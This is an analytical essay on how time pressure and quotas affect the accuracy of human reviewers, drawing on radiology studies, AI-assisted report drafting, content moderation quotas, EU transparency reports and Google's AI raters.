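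In practice, reviewers with weaker evidence also tend to approve more readily, because weak evidence gives them a reason to approve. Suppose 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, so correct items outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total should stop an item only if what they see is at least 49 times as likely in a wrong item as in a correct one. With a d′ (a measure of how well the reviewer can tell wrong items from correct ones) of 3, this rule gives a catch rate of 58%. With a d′ of 2 it gives 17%, and with a d′ of 1 it gives less than 0.1%. A hurried reviewer who sees little evidence and follows this rule will therefore approve almost everything, even if they are not lazy and do not trust the system too much.

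The pull toward approving weakens if missing an error is worse than stopping a correct item, and it disappears if the miss is 49 times as bad. Quotas push reviewers back toward approving, because approving usually takes one click while rejecting may require a written reason. Each rejection visibly leaves less of the hour for other items, whereas nobody may ever notice a missed error.

Inspectors seem to respond to how common faults are. In *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), factory inspectors caught a smaller share of faults when the incoming goods had fewer of them. The analysis suggested they were trying to keep the percentage of faulty goods leaving the factory constant. Quicker feedback on their performance halved the share of faults they missed, so the habit could be changed.

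With less time per item, a reviewer can also approve more items without lowering any standard. Someone searching for a fault rejects an item only after finding something, so they approve it by default if time runs out. A shorter search also produces fewer false alarms, because the reviewer has less time to come across something that merely looks wrong. Ghylin and colleagues found that the same kind of curve fitted false alarms about as well as it fitted bomb detections. In a log, a reviewer who ran out of time can therefore look just like one who has become lenient.

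Experiments give mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI help in pathology, found that reliance on the AI's estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the advice. Participants' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The difference in reliance is small, but it is worrying that people may rely more on the AI without feeling less confident. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure increased excessive reliance only marginally when participants saw the AI's answer after making their own decision. An earlier experiment that it cites found that giving people less time to revise their first answer usually made them rely on the AI less. These results are compatible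 if hurried people keep whatever answer stands when they do nothing, which was their own answer in the earlier experiment but is the AI's in an approval queue.

### What experts see in half a second

The formula sets the catch rate to zero until the dead time ends, which is wrong for some experts. In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists and cytologists (specialists who examine cells under a microscope) could tell normal from abnormal medical images better than chance after seeing them for a quarter of a second. People without the training could not. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, the radiologists' d′ was about 0.7 at a quarter of a second and up to about 1 at two seconds.

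Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16 for a single breast, but they did no better than chance when asked to mark the lesion on an outline of the breast. Their d′ was still about 0.6 when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They seem to have picked up a faint difference in the texture of the whole tissue, mostly in the fine detail.

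This signal doesn't simply grow into a full diagnosis if the radiologist keeps looking. Raat and colleagues compared radiologists who had half a second with others who could look for as long as they liked, but whom they told to give a first impression and not to search. The second group did no better overall. Ordinary viewing of mammograms, with searching, had reached a d′ of 1.9 in earlier work. There seem to be two processes, a fast impression that is complete almost at once and a slower search that follows the curve. If the impression alone gives a catch rate g, a better formula is

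$$P(t) = g + (a-g)\left(1 - e^{-(t-d)/\tau}\right) \ \text{ for } t > d, \qquad P(t) = g \ \text{ for } t \le d$$

A head start of g = 0.1 raises the illustrative catch rate from 14% to 22% at 15 seconds but only from 73% to 75% at 60 seconds, so it matters mainly for very short reviews.

The value of g depends on how many false alarms the employer will accept, so this does not by itself justify allowing experts only a few seconds. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 who stops 10% of correct items catches 39% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 decisions of which 2% are wrong, that means 78 errors caught and 980 correct decisions stopped. If the reviewer may stop only 1% of correct items, the catch rate falls to 9%. In the experiment by Oestmann and colleagues, a quarter of a second was enough to catch 70% of the obvious cancers but only 30% of the subtle ones, at a false alarm rate of 20%. Stopping images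 at random at that rate would have caught 20% of both kinds.

First impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough with their own earlier ratings to meet a minimum standard of reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

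These findings are hard to extend to reviewers of benefit claims or software. The radiologists in the study by Raat and colleagues read thousands of mammograms a year, and a mammogram is a single picture that the eye can take in at a glance, unlike a forty-page file. An experienced caseworker may well sense on the first page that something is wrong, but the experiments tested only images, and a caseworker who has to give a reason for stopping a claim still needs to find the error.

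### Why slow reviews can look worse in logs

An organisation that compares the catch rates of short and long reviews in its own records could easily conclude, wrongly, that spending less time catches more errors. In a study by Ghylin and colleagues, trained screeners spent an average of 5.7 seconds on the bombs they found and 8.9 seconds on those they missed.

Part of the explanation is that screeners stop searching when they find the bomb but otherwise continue until they give up. Misses took about as long as correct approvals of harmless bags, as one would expect if the screener had searched and found nothing in both cases. The other part is that people take longer on hard items and get them wrong more often. Suppose a queue holds easy and hard errors, each type with its own illustrative curve. The easy errors have a ceiling of 0.95 and a time constant of 15 seconds, the hard ones have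 a ceiling of 0.7 and a time constant of 60 seconds, and the dead time is 10 seconds for both.

| | Catch rate at 30 s | Catch rate at 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 70% | 92% |
| Hard errors | 20% | 40% |

In a hypothetical example, reviewers sensibly spend 30 seconds on easy items and 60 on hard ones. In the log, short reviews catch 70% of errors and long ones 40%. If the manager then limits every review to 30 seconds, the catch rate for errors in hard items halves, and easy items are checked no better than before.

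In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2002) tracked the eye movements of three experienced mammographers and six trainees as they read 40 cases. The mammographers found 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, and the trainees found 46% within 40 seconds. Searching for longer yielded few new lesions and brought a greater risk of error. Longer searching may itself cause mistakes, or the images may have been harder, since the readers chose their own times and presumably spent longest on the images that puzzled them. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

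Logs can also make extra time look more valuable than it is, because careful reviewers may both take longer and know more. Adjusting for file length or case type helps, but records rarely show how difficult a case seemed to the reviewer.

The effect of time can be separated from that of difficulty if someone other than the reviewer sets the time. Oestmann and colleagues fixed how long each X-ray stayed visible, so the drop in detection of subtle cancers from 74% to 30% is an effect of time, not difficulty. An organisation could do the same by randomly assigning seeded errors to different time limits. Self-paced work can sometimes give similar results. In *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, Drury and Forsman (1996) had twelve practised people search computer displays, either until they found the target or for a fixed time, and the two methods differed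 significantly in only one of fifteen comparisons. But reviewers with a queue waiting give up early, which people who search until they find the target never do.

It also matters whether people know the time limit in advance. A reviewer who knows they have 20 seconds may go straight to the page most likely to contain an error, which they wouldn't do in the first 20 seconds of an ordinary review. Memory researchers often avoid this problem by interrupting people at unpredictable moments. For studying quotas, a known limit is probably more realistic, since staff on a quota know how fast they have to work and will have found their own shortcuts.

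## Do hurried radiologists miss more?

Radiologists often interpret medical scans under time pressure. Hospital computers record when they finish each report, and colleagues later find some of their mistakes, so radiology has more evidence than most professions about how experts perform when they hurry. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary hospital records, in which radiologists chose how long to spend on each scan, but in one small experiment the researchers set the pace.

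### Reading at twice the normal speed

The experiment, a 2015 pilot, used 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a teaching hospital. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections through the body, often hundreds of them. The researchers sorted the scans into four levels of difficulty and determined how long each of five qualified radiologists normally took to write a report. Each radiologist then received 12 randomly assigned scans to report at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty to report twice as fast.

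The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The P value was .032, so a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if speed made no difference.

The experiment is better evidence about speed than much larger studies of hospital records, because the researchers set the pace. But its small size is a serious weakness. The P value treats the 120 reports as independent, but they came from only five people, who may differ a lot in how well they work under time pressure. If speed made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, four or more of the five would still do worse at the faster pace about 19% of the time. Even if the 120 reports were independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

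The radiologists also read different scans at each speed. With only 12 scans per set, one set could by chance contain more subtle tumours than the other, even though they were matched by difficulty. The misses per scan aren't catch rates, because a scan can contain several abnormalities or none.

These five radiologists also had to halve their time suddenly, whereas those who have always worked quickly have had years to learn which images deserve attention. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that naturally fast readers are careless, but better evidence of what happens when an employer abruptly raises a quota, at least until the staff adapt.

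### Busy shifts

Radiologists on call have little control over how many patients arrive, so comparing busy and quiet periods comes closer to a natural experiment. Radiology Business reported on one such comparison by Benjamin Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues at Duke University Hospital. They examined more than 500 weekend shifts between 2011 and 2015, in which residents (doctors training as specialists) gave preliminary readings of over 4,500 CT scans. The overall discrepancy rate was 4.8%.

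For each scan, the researchers counted the CTs read in the 30 minutes before and after it. Residents were more likely to make a significant or critical error when this count was high. Their odds of a miss were also nearly three times as high on busier shifts.

The 30-minute count partly separates speed from difficulty. Hard scans take longer, so fewer fit in the same period, and difficulty alone would tend to link errors with low counts. The researchers instead found that errors were linked with high counts. Busy periods may still differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are or how often the phone rings. The hospital seems to have thought interruptions contributed to the problem, because it brought in a coordinator to manage calls at peak times.

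A smaller Dutch study, described in Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, is harder to interpret. Ömer Kasalak and colleagues at the University of Groningen collected 49 CT reports with a later addendum describing an error. They compared each radiologist's workload on the day of the error with that person's daily average, using relative value units, a points system that gives complex examinations more weight. Workload on error days was 121% of the average, although 15 of the 49 errors happened on days of below-average work.

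Some or all of that 21% could appear even if workload had no effect on accuracy. A day with 60 scans offers three times as many chances of an error as a day with 20, so busy days will be over-represented in any list of errors. If every scan carries the same risk, the expected volume on an error day is

$$V_{\text{error day}} = \mu\,(1 + s^2)$$

where μ is the radiologist's average daily volume and s is the standard deviation of that volume as a fraction of the average. A radiologist whose output varies by 30% from day to day would show a 9% excess on error days without being any less careful. Variation of 46% would produce the whole 21%.

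The same problem affects a comparison in Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, in which radiologists read an average of 34 scans in error-free shifts and 47 in shifts with an error. It also affects work by Hanna and colleagues on almost three million cases, in which radiologists averaged 11 examinations an hour in error-free shifts and 13 in shifts with an error.

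Dividing the number of errors by the number of scans avoids the problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, did this for more than 250,000 CT and MRI scans, mostly of the brain and spine, at one American academic hospital. The hospital's quality reviews found 643 errors between 2014 and 2020. The last column below is simple arithmetic that assumes a nine-hour shift without breaks.

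| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans | Time per scan over nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 | 28 minutes or more |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 | 19 to 27 minutes |
| 29 or more | 2.60 | under 19 minutes |

The rate roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom. This is the best evidence that busier shifts carry more risk per scan, but Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. With two groups the boundary was 26 scans, and with four groups the lowest boundary was 24. Shifts ran from six to twelve hours, so 26 scans could mean anywhere from about 14 to 28 minutes each. Ivanovic and colleagues also didn't adjust for scan complexity. They suspect that the busiest shifts contained more simple scans, which would make the effect of volume look smaller than it is.

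Two of the paper's headline percentages are wrong. It reports that the error rate was 226% higher on shifts of 67 to 90 scans than on the quietest shifts, but 3.03 per 1,000 is 2.26 times 1.34, or 126% higher. It also estimates that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would cut them by 43%.

### Did the missed findings get less time?

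Two studies checked whether radiologists had spent less time on the scans they got wrong, as one might expect if lack of time causes misses. Neither study found that they had.

*Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) compared 564 examinations that contained an error with 1,019 that didn't, matched by radiologist and type of examination. It estimated reading time as the minutes since the radiologist had finished the previous report. The examinations with errors took longer (16.3 minutes on average against 14.8) and came from busier shifts (50 examinations against 45). After adjustment for other factors, longer reading times and higher shift volumes were both associated with more errors.

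These findings are compatible. Patient numbers and staffing largely determine how busy a shift is, but radiologists choose how long to spend on each scan, so the longer times probably reflect harder scans. Matching scans by type of examination does not remove this difference in difficulty, since one head scan can be much harder to read than another.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a smaller comparison by Stefan Lazic at St George's, a London teaching hospital. He took 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays in which the reporter had apparently overlooked something. He matched each with an error-free scan reported by the same person, of the same body part, for the same clinical reason and at about the same time of day. The CT scans with errors had taken 25.8 minutes to report and the error-free ones 25.0. The X-rays with errors had taken 1.2 minutes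 and the error-free ones 1.0.

Lazic's data can't rule out much, because there were so few scans and the times varied widely. A rough calculation from his figures gives a range for the CT scans from about eight minutes less on the missed cases than on the comparison scans to about ten minutes more. The recorded times also included interruptions. A radiologist could therefore have spent a quarter less time actually reviewing the scans with errors without the comparison detecting it.

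Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 CT scans of the bowel that seven radiologists at two British hospitals had searched for cancers and polyps, the growths from which many bowel cancers develop. Because scans with polyps take longer to report, the researchers measured each radiologist's average time on only the scans that radiologist called normal. They compared this with the share of all the radiologist's patients in whom doctors later confirmed a polyp or cancer. Slower radiologists found slightly more. Taking 16% more time was associated with a 1% higher detection rate, but seven people are too few to establish whether time made the difference or the slower radiologists were simply better.

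The number of these scans a radiologist had already read that day had a clearer effect. Doctors confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of the patients whose scans came first in a radiologist's day, but in 7.6% of those whose scans came fifth or later. At one hospital, radiologists read faster as the day went on. At the other, their time on normal scans stayed the same. Detection fell at both, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Tired readers may look for just as long but notice less. The drop could also have occurred because radiologists read the more urgent cases first, though both hospitals normally went in date order.

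None of the studies of hospital records fully separates the effect of speed from that of difficulty. The Duke study comes closest, because difficult scans would have biased its result in the opposite direction. The 2015 pilot does separate them, but it had only five readers.

### Should anyone limit how fast radiologists read?

Michael Raskin, a Florida radiologist with a law degree, wrote in the ACR Bulletin (2020), the magazine of the American College of Radiology, about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. A 64-year-old man on blood thinners had hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported a swelling on the scalp but allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull, and the man died. A lawyer obtained a computer record of the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed 6 minutes and 27 seconds spent on 691 images, or about half a second each. The first parties settled for $2 million,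 so no jury considered the argument about reading speed.

Raskin objects that there is no accepted standard for how long a radiologist should spend on a scan, and no valid evidence that fast readers are reckless or slow ones more careful. The College had no guideline on minimum speed. He adds that radiologists scroll through the stack of images as if watching a film, looking for something that suddenly stands out, rather than studying the images one at a time.

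He is right that seconds per image is a poor measure. In a 2022 review of the case for mandatory limits, seven radiologists and vision researchers add that software can present the same scan in slices one or five millimetres thick. A rule based on time per image would require five times as long for the thinner slices. Neither his objection nor theirs applies to time per scan.

The 2022 reviewers also estimated, from typical annual output in private practice, that an American radiologist now reads about 34 abdominal CT scans a day. With 90 minutes set aside for phone calls, breaks and meetings, that leaves under ten minutes per scan, or 0.86 seconds per image. They conclude that reading an image in less than a second is the current standard of care and so can't be negligent. That may be legally sound, but the usual pace can still be too fast to catch errors reliably.

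Their main argument against caps is that nobody knows where to set them. They cite the 80-hour weekly limit for American residents as a warning. The doctor behind it said he had worked out the number "on my porch", and a later meta-analysis found no uniform benefit to patient safety. They warn that a cap could leave scans unread or lengthen the working day. They also doubt that slowing people down would reliably help. In one laboratory search task, it had no apparent effect on errors, and in another study, residents' late observations were more often false alarms than real findings. They would rather measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy for each radiologist before anyone writes a rule.

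Some researchers already propose limits. In a 2024 American paper, Ivanovic and colleagues argue for 19 to 26 scans per shift. They note that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour in 2012, no more than two of them complex, and that its Japanese counterpart recommended at most four an hour in 2022. Over nine hours these limits would allow 54 and 36 scans, far more than Ivanovic and colleagues propose. Obaro and colleagues propose at least 20 minutes per bowel scan and no more than four in a row without a break. They took the 20 minutes from the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster of their two hospitals, so it reflects how long fresh radiologists already took and doesn't show how much time they need for acceptable accuracy.

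There is a precedent for a minimum time in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while withdrawing it. Doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw the camera had detection rates less than half those of slower colleagues, and many services in Britain, Europe and the United States now use withdrawal time as a measure of quality. But colonoscopy is a fairly uniform task, while a radiologist's day may include both a wrist X-ray and a full-body trauma scan. The European staffing guidance *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* found no standard way to combine such different work into one total. Hospitals that calculate workload often do so in a way that makes their own look as large as possible.

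Both sides accept that accuracy must fall above some reading speed. The 2022 reviewers call this "almost certain" and allow that regulation may eventually be necessary. Their preference for letting radiologists regulate themselves makes sense where radiologists control their own pace. But an employer who sets a quota or pays by the scan has already made a rule about speed, probably without the evidence the reviewers would require for a cap.

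### What happens to reading time with AI

AI could ease this conflict if it shortened reading without making it less careful, but the time it saves varies widely. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a system at an American hospital group that drafts X-ray reports for radiologists to edit. Radiologists averaged 160 seconds per report over 11,980 X-rays with the system, down from 189 seconds in their earlier work. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists' average time fell from 114 to 105 seconds, which could have been chance, and one of them became slower. For prostate scans, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one study in which time fell from 170 to 66 seconds and another in which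 it rose from about 4.0 to 4.7 minutes.

The largest time saving on X-rays comes from a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026). Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays at least four weeks later with a system that put urgent films first and drafted the findings. Median time per film fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for films that the AI classed as normal. The AI session always came second, so some of the gain may come from having seen the films before. The two sessions also used different software to record the times.

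There is less evidence on accuracy. In the study by Huang and colleagues, other radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, but these corrections, like reverts in software, depend on someone noticing the mistake. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than colleagues who worked without them, scoring 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist still checked every report.

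Sridharan and colleagues recorded what radiologists changed in the AI's findings but did not assess accuracy. Radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 47% of cases, so they were not simply accepting everything. They added a finding that the AI had missed in only 3%. To notice a missed finding, a radiologist must search the whole image rather than check a place the AI has already marked. The low figure could mean that the AI missed very little or that the radiologists had largely stopped searching.

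Omissions are a risk with AI drafts. According to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, evaluators of one large set of chest X-rays judged that AI reports missed findings in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' own reports. A second reader can still catch many omissions at that rate, provided that the reader searches the image. Twelve seconds may be enough to catch some of them. In the chest X-ray experiment by Oestmann and colleagues, observers got similar results with four seconds and with unlimited time. But those observers were looking only for lung cancer, while the Singapore radiologists had to open the film, consider many possible findings and sign the report.

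These trials didn't track what radiologists did with the time they saved, so it is largely unknown whether it went to harder cases. In Singapore, radiologists became faster on every category of film. Even for the 28 critical films, the median time fell from 3 minutes to 1.9, though a drop like that could be chance in so small a group. Huang and colleagues treat their saving as extra capacity, describing it as a reduction from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67 for the same number of X-rays.

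Hospitals have strong reasons to use AI to have each radiologist read more cases. At the hospital in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (2020), on-call work quadrupled in 15 years with no increase in staff. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) describes pressure on radiologists to read more as payment rates fall. The 2022 review discusses a scenario in which AI does half the work, managers employ fewer radiologists to save money, and those who remain have more cases each.

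Higher volume is especially risky if AI also takes away the easy scans. In a hypothetical department, half the scans are simple and need 2 minutes each, and half are complex and need 10. The average is 6 minutes, so radiologists can just meet a quota of 10 scans an hour. If AI takes over all the simple scans and the quota stays the same, radiologists have only 6 minutes for each complex scan instead of the 10 it needs, so they have to rush every one.

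## What do quotas do to content moderation and data annotation?

Social media companies use software to remove much of the clear-cut material, and people review part of what remains. The cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing, according to *Inside content moderation* (2025) from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Radiologists could similarly be left with only the hard scans if software handled the easy ones.

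Quotas in content moderation and data annotation leave workers little time for complex cases. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 content moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). These moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to *Judgement call* (2025), an account of the study from Chatterjee's university, the University of Queensland. That range matches the quota, since 1,500 items in eight hours allows 19.2 seconds each without breaks and 16.8 with an hour of breaks. In that time a moderator has to load the post, read or watch it, recall the right rule and enter a decision.

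Employers also expect moderators to be right at least 95% of the time, according to the researchers' own summary, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025). That target permits 75 mistakes in a shift of 1,500 items and doesn't distinguish between types of mistake. Most items reach a moderator because an algorithm or a user has flagged them. If 4% of the flags were wrong, a moderator who removed every flagged post without checking it would still meet the target, despite removing 60 innocent posts a day.

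### How moderators save seconds

Moderators under a quota tended to take the quick items first and leave complex ones waiting. Suppose a shift's quota is 1,500 items, of which 1,350 are easy and need 12 seconds each, and 150 are hard and need 84 seconds each. Together they take exactly eight hours, so the quota is achievable on paper. But every item counts equally toward the quota, and a hard item takes as long as seven easy ones, so a moderator who falls behind has an incentive to skip the hard ones.

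Moderators can skip items only if the software lets them choose. An expert told Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation that studied this work with the German development agency GIZ, about moderators who could not skip any of their "tickets". Moderators who cannot skip don't leave hard items for later, but they have to decide them as quickly as the easy ones.

The design of the screen also influences decisions. Chatterjee and colleagues watched one moderator over a shared screen and saw that taking down a post or ending a live stream needed two steps, while de-ranking (leaving a post up but showing it to fewer people) needed four. She said she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took. She skipped items flagged for it, so posts such as impersonations often stayed fully visible until another moderator stepped in. On some platforms, moderators were instead more likely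 to take the quicker option and remove such posts altogether.

If de-ranking an item takes two extra clicks of two seconds each, and a tenth of the items deserve it, de-ranking all of them adds ten minutes to a shift, enough time to review about 31 items at the required pace. Those numbers are illustrative, but they show how two extra clicks on a form can change what a platform's policy means in practice.

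Moderators also followed the software's cues. One moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every word highlighted in yellow from profiles, and the researchers saw her delete flagged words without considering the context. The tools often showed a post without the conversation around it, which made jokes harder to recognise. More time per item would have helped her little, because she was following instructions and could not see some of the evidence.

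Over time, moderators condensed long, changing rulebooks into short private lists of violations they could recognise without much thought. Chatterjee and colleagues describe four processes behind a decision: recognising patterns, personal perceptions, knowledge shared among colleagues, and optimising the work. Only the last is plainly a response to the quota. The others would exist at any speed, although haste probably makes moderators rely on them more. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that these processes produce decisions that are plausible rather than consistent with one another.

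Some of their remedies would leave more of the 19 seconds for the post itself without changing the quota. They recommend giving every kind of enforcement the same number of steps, making the rules quicker to look up and grouping posts by type of violation.

### What sixteen interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence that a mechanism exists. A log would record that a moderator removed an item in two steps and nine seconds, but not that the moderator had avoided a better option because it took four steps, or that a supervisor had asked for yellow words to disappear. The researchers also watched people work, which gave them firmer evidence than recollection for a few of these habits.

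The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many more mistakes moderators make at 1,500 items than they would at 750. It also can't show how common the habits are, because it covered only 16 people, and moderators who agree to talk despite strict non-disclosure agreements may be unhappier than their colleagues. Their tight targets also came with low pay, vague training and insecure jobs. One freelancer's work group received a message that anyone who couldn't complete the targets could leave. It is impossible to separate the effect of the quota from that of the threat, and perhaps unrealistic to try, because the employer uses the threat to enforce the quota.

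So the headline of the researchers' summary, that labour conditions "directly affect" how well the internet is policed, is stronger than the evidence on outcomes. A platform could settle this by randomly assigning moderators one of two quotas and comparing how many seeded errors each group catches. Patent offices come closer to such a test, because the time they allow an examiner changes with promotion.

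### Quotas enforced by software

Other recent evidence on quotas is also mostly testimony. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) described "gruelling targets" for moderators who work for companies such as Meta and TikTok through outsourcing firms. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 professionals from technology companies and civil society, who blamed poor moderation partly on underinvestment and exploitative labour practices. She also writes that a typical moderator decides hundreds of items a day, in seconds each, but this comes from Sarah Roberts's research of 2016 and 2019 and is not a new measurement. Someone with 500 items in eight hours would have nearly a minute for each, three times as long as the moderators in India.

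Aapti Institute drew on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations to describe algorithmic management, in which software takes over parts of a manager's job. Workers receive tasks in a queue and must often finish one before seeing the next. The software measures their speed, accuracy and volume, and a poor score can lead to a warning or removal. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task. A consultation participant said workers were not allowed a single mistake.

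Speed targets probably put more pressure on workers than accuracy targets, because software can time every decision, whereas a mistake appears in the figures only if someone checks that item again. Companies may also track mouse movements, keystrokes and time spent "idle". This tracking could record moderators as idle while they are carefully reading a long thread. One expert told Aapti Institute that such monitoring can lead companies to poor conclusions about workers.

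A quota can also lengthen the working day instead of shortening each review. Aapti Institute cites earlier research in which workers who missed their targets put in unpaid overtime. If a moderator takes ten hours to review 1,500 items but the employer records only eight, the average time per item is 24 seconds, but the recorded hours give 19.2. An outsider who divided paid hours by output would therefore underestimate the time per item and miss the two unpaid hours.

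### What the platforms' EU reports reveal about errors

Platforms have much better data on mistakes than any interviewer, and European law makes them publish some of it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months, using common templates since July 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act* (2025) lists what the reports must cover, including content removed, accounts closed, the accuracy of automated systems and the moderation teams.

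The accuracy figures in this list are for the software. For human moderators, platforms report how many they employ, broken down by language, as Kieran Maynard notes in his description of the tables. The reports also give a median time to act on a notice of illegal content. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms count this in hours from receiving the notice to acting on it, so it includes the time the notice spent waiting. Nobody can work out from these reports how long moderators look at a post or how many mistakes they make.

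The performance of moderation software matters here because moderators rely on its flags. Platforms report three measures of it. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were justified. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software acted on. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025, some of which are below.

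| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

When violations are rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare they are. This is why YouTube's figures for users' content are mathematically compatible, although they look contradictory. If they all came from one sample, about 1.1% of the posts in it broke the rules. Among 100,000 posts, the system would have acted correctly on fewer than two of roughly 1,080 violations, and a system that never removed anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. For the same reason, Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its software missed nearly half the violations.

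It is doubtful that YouTube's software misses almost everything. The company may have counted violations in some unusual way, and Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the figure. All of these numbers have the same problem, which Wei, Zufall and Jia warned about in 2024 in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*. The Act asks for indicators of accuracy without specifying which posts to test or who determines the right answer, so a company could report whichever measure makes it look best. They recommended precision and recall, and argued that publishing the underlying counts of right and wrong decisions would let anyone calculate the other measures.

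The templates adopted later that year require precision and recall, which addresses part of the objection. But they leave each platform to justify its own choice of indicator, and confusion has followed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that 97.6% of TikTok's automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate. That number is TikTok's precision in the table, and it covers only posts the system acted on, not those it left up.

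A moderation system's measured precision also depends on the people who check its flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 posts and 100 of the flags are wrong, so its true precision is 90%. If the people rechecking the flags are in a hurry and notice only 20 of the 100 errors, the platform will calculate a precision of 98%. Moderators who delete highlighted words without reading the context would inflate the figure in this way, and a manager could then cite it as a reason to give them even less time. The published reports aren't designed to reveal whether this happens.

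It is also unclear which decisions people made. Besides publishing six-monthly reports, platforms must send an EU database a record of each restriction they impose, and the eight platforms submitted 630 million records in the half-year. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X had dealt with practically all the posts on the day users created them.

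Comparing the volume of decisions across platforms is not as easy as the European Commission claims in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content, but the DSA database contains about 170,000. For Facebook, the two sources roughly agree.

Appeals give some outside evidence of moderation mistakes. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the 52% isn't an error rate for moderation. It also combines mistakes by software and by people, so it can't be used to judge a quota.

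### Shorter timers for the people who rate Google's AI

Data annotators label or rate material that companies use to train and test AI systems. Many now review AI output directly by assessing chatbot answers. In September 2025 the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* described raters who work for Google through contractors such as GlobalLogic. They reported rising pressure and shorter time limits. One said her time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each.

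Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 more than halves the time left for checking facts. If a task involves comparing two 500-word responses, reading both once at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old limit and 11 under the new one. The reading speed and the number of responses are assumptions. A rater who runs out of time can still judge whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but may have to guess whether it is true.

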